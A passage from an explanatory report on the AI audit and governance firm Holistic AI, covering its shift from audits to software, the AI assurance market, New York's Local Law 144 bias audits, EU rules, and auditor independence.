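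If so, the company was willing to give a paying client bad news. The size of the change is less certain. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article, so one failure could count several times. KPMG also sells these audits.

On its sales page, *Independent Audit under the Digital Services Act*, Holistic AI calls the Wikipedia audit the first under the Act. It was the first audit of Wikipedia, but eighteen other services were audited in the same round.

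### From auditing company to software company

Behrens introduced Holistic AI in 2022 as an "algorithm auditing company". By September 2023 it was selling audits to users of its platform. By December 2024 it called itself the maker of a governance platform and said its audits helped inform the software. A Holistic AI guide to its current website lists "AI System Audits" last among six solutions, with a link to customer stories rather than a description of the service.

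The company's New York work has changed in a similar way. In 2024 it was the named auditor of Sense's chatbot. Holistic AI's *NYC Local Law 144* now offers to "support the analysis and documentation" so that a third-party auditor can work faster, though the company may still audit some clients itself.

The change makes commercial sense because every audit takes specialists' time, while software can run the same tests on thousands of systems. Software is also better suited to the continuous monitoring that the founders had recommended.

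Much of the UCL method is still recognisable in the platform. Its automated tests cover bias, robustness, efficacy, privacy and transparency, nearly the same five risks as in the founders' OECD summary. It also assigns and tracks repairs, as the mitigation stage required. Assurance has changed the most. An auditor used to declare that a system met a standard, but now the platform collects evidence and the customer's own managers sign off. The seven access levels have no obvious place in the platform, perhaps because a company testing its own systems can usually see as much as it likes, though that would not apply to AI it buys from a supplier.

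### Free tools and continuing work with UCL

Holistic AI OSL is an open-source library for developers who want to reduce bias in a model or explain its decisions. Anyone can read the code to check how it calculates a measure. The company also runs the Holistic AI Tracker, a free website for following AI laws and related news around the world.

Besides the joint research on agents, the company and UCL announced a two-day competition, the Great Agent Hack, for 15 and 16 November 2025 at the university's East London campus. Holistic AI (2025) expected 200 researchers, engineers and students to compete for prizes worth $65,000. One of the three tracks was for agents that perform well under pressure, and another was for agents whose reasoning people can follow. These two tracks correspond roughly to robustness and explainability in the audit method. In the third track, "Dear Grandma", teams would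 test agents for harmful behaviour. The announcement quoted the directors of two UCL centres that supported the event, neither of whom was Treleaven.

### Customers, funding and headquarters

Holistic AI's customer lists are its own claims. In October 2025 it named Unilever, the insurer Mapfre and the recruitment group Allegis as customers. Its biography *Emre Kazim* adds Michelin, Wikimedia and Writer, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) repeats a claim that Siemens and Starling Bank are customers. The lists do not show what each customer bought, but Wikimedia and Starling bought audits, and an unnamed "Senior IT Leader" at Allegis praises the platform in a testimonial on Holistic AI's page *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*.

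The only available funding figure is weak. An entry titled *Holistic AI* in an online software directory gives "Approximately $35M, May 2024", which could mean a single investment or the total up to that date. Holistic AI's about page mentions a "globally distributed team" but gives no headcount.

The company seems to have moved its headquarters from London to California. Behrens placed it in London in 2022, its announcements in late 2024 came from San Jose, and AI Magazine gave California as its headquarters in September 2026. The about page lists an office in San Francisco first and one in London second, but calls neither the headquarters. The software directory still lists London. The British company, Holistic AI Limited, is still listed as the seller of Safeguard, a tool for testing and monitoring language models, on Microsoft's online marketplace.

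### How well do the products work?

There is little independent evidence about Holistic AI's software. Its page on the review site TrustRadius has no user rating or price. In October 2024, the research firm Gartner named Holistic AI one of five "Cool Vendors" in AI security, but this is an analyst's opinion of a promising company rather than a measurement of its software.

The company's numbers are hard to interpret. It claims to have assured more than 100 AI projects and 20,000 algorithms, or roughly 200 algorithms per project if both figures are near the true totals. MindBridge's whole suite had just over 60 algorithms, so the total depends heavily on what the company counts as an algorithm. It also advertises more than 15 integrations on one page and more than 20 on another, while Holistic AI's *Shadow AI Discovery* lists more than 50 connected sources. These may be counts of different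 things.

A fair test of the scanner would be to hide a known number of unapproved systems in a company's accounts and count how many it finds. To judge Guardian Agents, a buyer would need to know how many harmful actions they stop and how many harmless ones they block by mistake. Holistic AI gives none of these figures on its main product pages.

Outsiders can check more of the audit work because they can read the New York summaries and the Wikipedia reports. But Albert notes that Digital Services Act auditors usually describe their methods and evidence vaguely, so researchers have struggled to identify either.

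## Where does Holistic AI fit in the market for AI assurance?

Holistic AI sells governance software and audits in an industry its founders expected to emerge. In their 2024 paper, Koshiyama and colleagues predicted that a new business of "Auditing and Assurance of Algorithms" would grow exponentially over the following decade. They compared it to financial audit and expected the law to require algorithm audits too. They predicted that certificates would follow, perhaps for whole systems, for single qualities such as privacy, or for the engineers, and that insurers would then sell policies priced according to the risk in each vertical.

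### The forecast and the figures

The most detailed official figures on the AI assurance market come from the UK. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the technology department, DSIT, estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance there and employed about 12,600 people. Their gross value added, the value of their output minus the goods and services they bought to produce it, was about £1.01 billion.

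Only 84 of these firms specialised in assurance. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did the work in-house. The specialists contributed about £360 million, or a little over £4 million each. A 2023 government study had found just 17 specialists, though some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search.

The founders were right that an industry would appear, but so far it doesn't look much like financial audit. Financial auditors come from outside the company they audit, whereas the largest group of firms in the British count builds AI itself. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market.

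In 2024, DSIT projected that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent pace of roughly 18% a year. The 2025 roadmap raised the figure to £18.8 billion, or about 30% a year, but this is closer to an ambition than a forecast because it depends on barriers to AI adoption coming down.

These figures are also not fully independent evidence. The DSIT unit behind the 2024 report used to be the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which is one of the affiliations listed on the founders' paper. The government also wants the industry to grow. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis.

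Certification has come more slowly, and in November 2024 the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance. In its roadmap, the government considered certifying the people who do the work, certifying their processes, or accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with the people because it judged the market too immature for the other two. A consortium has since taken on the task. According to techUK's *DSIT’s AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the work on professional standards. BCS's *AI assurance* lists a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics among the consortium's planned outputs. AI auditors in Britain can decline to sign the code, so it won't restrict who can practise in the way that licensing does for financial auditors.

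The prediction about insurance is harder to check, because the official count does not separate out insurers.

### Where the customers come from

DSIT found that most buyers wanted assurance to protect their reputations. British buyers were also increasingly looking at foreign laws, particularly New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's AI Act.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs or promotion in the city. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

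The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the date it began using the tool, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also publish the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

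Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio. In one worked example in the rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" places 75% of Hispanic men above the median score but only 25% of Asian women, an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination.

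Employers can also fall outside the law fairly easily. The rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the tool at 30% and an interview at 40% does not need an audit.

The EU's Digital Services Act creates fewer customers but requires much broader audits. It requires them of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its rules on independence are stricter than New York's. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The fee may not depend on the result, and no auditor may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

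The EU AI Act creates less work for outside auditors than its reputation suggests. It treats AI systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education as high-risk, but their developers may carry out the required assessment themselves. Assessment by an outside organisation, approved by a national authority, is mainly for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose developers have not fully applied the EU's official technical standards. It is also for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

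The Act's original timetable applied the duties for hiring tools from August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, which gives buyers a reason to wait. The self-assessment rule also favours software over audits, since a developer that assesses itself needs test results and documents more than an outsider's opinion. This fits Holistic AI's move from audits to software.

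Management standards may also bring Holistic AI some customers. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and in 2025 Britain's national accreditation body was running a pilot to accredit the firms that certify organisations against it. A certificate shows that a company has suitable procedures, but not that any particular system is fair or accurate.

### Holistic AI's competitors

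| Kind of supplier | Examples | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Governance software firms | Holistic AI, Credo AI | Software for listing, testing and documenting AI systems |
| Specialist auditors | BABL AI, Eticas | Audits of particular systems, often for one law |
| Accountancy, consulting and standards firms | KPMG, BSI | Audits or testing alongside a much larger business |
| Evaluators of frontier models | UK AI Security Institute, METR | Tests of what the most capable models can do |

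Holistic AI belongs mainly in the first row, but it has also been a leading auditor in New York. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group, a human resources consultancy, each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. There were only 44 reports, about nine of them from Holistic AI, so a company could lead this market and still need another source of income.

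Kazim told Behrens in 2022 that law firms and the large consultancies would eventually want a share of AI assurance work. KPMG already competes with Holistic AI, and BSI, Britain's national standards body, tests algorithms and datasets. These firms have long client lists and established names. Holistic AI's main advantage over them is probably its specialist software rather than its expertise, because a large consultancy can hire people who know how to calculate an impact ratio.

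The evaluators in the last row do a different job from auditors of a company's use of AI. Such an audit starts from a particular system and a rule that applies to it. For example, an auditor might check whether a bank's lending model treats applicants lawfully and whether somebody at the bank is responsible for it. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary use, such as past decisions and internal documents.

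A test for dangerous capabilities starts from a model and a possible disaster. The evaluator might ask whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or break into a computer network by itself. Evaluators can't learn much about this from ordinary use, so they have to draw out the most the model can do, for example by giving it tools and many attempts. A poor score may only mean that the evaluators didn't try hard enough.

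Neither kind of work can replace the other. Testing whether a model can help make weapons doesn't show whether it would reject qualified women for jobs, and a bias audit that gives a hiring tool an impact ratio of 1 doesn't measure how good the underlying model is at hacking. Holistic AI's red teaming uses some of the same techniques as frontier evaluation, but its purpose is to find weaknesses in a customer's system. The British government makes a similar division. Its AI Security Institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI rather than on assurance across the whole economy.

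Frontier evaluators also face a harder access problem, because both the model and the test questions may be secret. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, have piloted secure enclaves. These are protected computing environments where an evaluator can test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

### What happened in New York

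*Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) examined Local Law 144 from the auditors' side. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, ran the study with the American institute Data & Society between June 2023 and January 2024. Holistic AI was among the participants. The sample was small, and the report describes it inconsistently, as 15 interviews with 17 people in one passage and 17 interviews with 15 people in another.

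The auditors found the calculations easy but had trouble getting the data. Many employers did not record applicants' race or sex, and some argued that this meant they could not be biased. One client assumed that its applicants were half men and half women because the population is. Some auditors guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names, which the law does not allow.

Other clients paid for an audit and then kept it private. A person who had worked at a vendor said that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight". That figure comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb by which American regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Publishing a low ratio could invite a lawsuit, while the fine for not publishing was modest and nobody seemed to be imposing it.

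Groves could identify only about 20 employers that had published an audit, in a city with roughly 200,000 employers. The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures, because many employers don't use such tools, others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition, and an outsider can't tell either group from employers that are breaking the law. The auditors did credit the law with establishing a standard test, and said it had prompted some companies to handle AI more responsibly in general. Most participants sell audits or related services and would gain from a tougher law, but they had less reason to invent stories about bad data in their own work.

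Gerchick and colleagues studied the published results instead. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and extracting 116 audits from 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This result is compatible with a more reassuring figure from an earlier study that they cite, by Wright and others, which found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so a 4% failure rate means roughly one low ratio per report on average.

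Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed people whose race or sex was unknown, and the required calculations leave these people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much these people could change the results. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all x belong to this group, its true selection rate could be as low as s ÷ (n + x), if the tool rejected them all, or as high as (s + x) ÷ (n + x), if it selected them all.

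The city's sample audit shows how wide this range can be. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The sex or race of another 250 people was unknown. If they were all Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

In the worst case, this method suggests that the true values of 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. If the missing people had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, the share of ratios below 0.8 would fall to 28%.

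The choice of data could make an audit almost meaningless. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. The median-based formula for scoring tools is also weak, because an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could have equal numbers of men and women above the median and still interview hardly any women.

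The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on the law, expects stricter enforcement, which would benefit its own business and Holistic AI's.

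### Can a paid auditor be independent?

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for an audit that improves a company's reputation without making its AI safer or fairer. The risk is greater when nobody agrees on what an audit is. Groves found firms offering four different services under the New York law: preparing a client for an audit, conducting it, advising on repairs, and certifying that someone else had done it properly. Holistic AI has offered at least the first three. Some published audits also carried a verdict of "passed", although the law defines no pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor had passed tools when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

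Payment is a harder problem because the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for harsh verdicts may lose work. One of Groves's interviewees, whose firm prepared clients for audits, said that it could not be expected to serve job candidates and businesses at the same time. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but unlike most AI auditors, they answer to professional bodies and regulators that can punish them. Still, Wikipedia's harsher second audit suggests that a paid auditor can be critical.

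A firm that sells both advice on fixing a system and a verdict on that system has a further conflict of interest. Holistic AI's audit service has included both, so a negative verdict after the fixes would suggest that its own advice had failed. The preparation firm in Groves's study avoided this conflict by refusing to conduct audits, because it held that nothing an auditor does should count as advice.

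Kazim's comparison with a medical diagnosis offers a partial defence, because the person who found a fault often knows best how to repair it. But unlike a patient, who relies on a diagnosis of their own health, a job applicant has to rely on an audit that the employer or vendor bought. The Digital Services Act addresses the conflict by requiring at least 12 months between advice and audit. New York's rule disqualifies anyone who was involved in developing a tool, but does not make clear whether recommending changes to the tool counts as involvement.

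As researchers, Koshiyama and Kazim face a similar objection, because they forecast a growing need for audits and then sold them. They did publish the method, so competitors can use it and critics can examine it, but that doesn't make up for the lack of evidence that it works.

Kazim proposed addressing the lack of common standards by having firms agree on best practice for assessments and compete on how they deliver them. He thought in 2022 that this was still some years away. New York's law has since provided a small trial of the idea by giving every auditor the same formula. Even so, 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible under the city's formula. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison.

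A shared standard therefore needs somebody to check that auditors follow it. Otherwise, audit firms can compete on leniency as well as quality, and clients may prefer the lenient ones.
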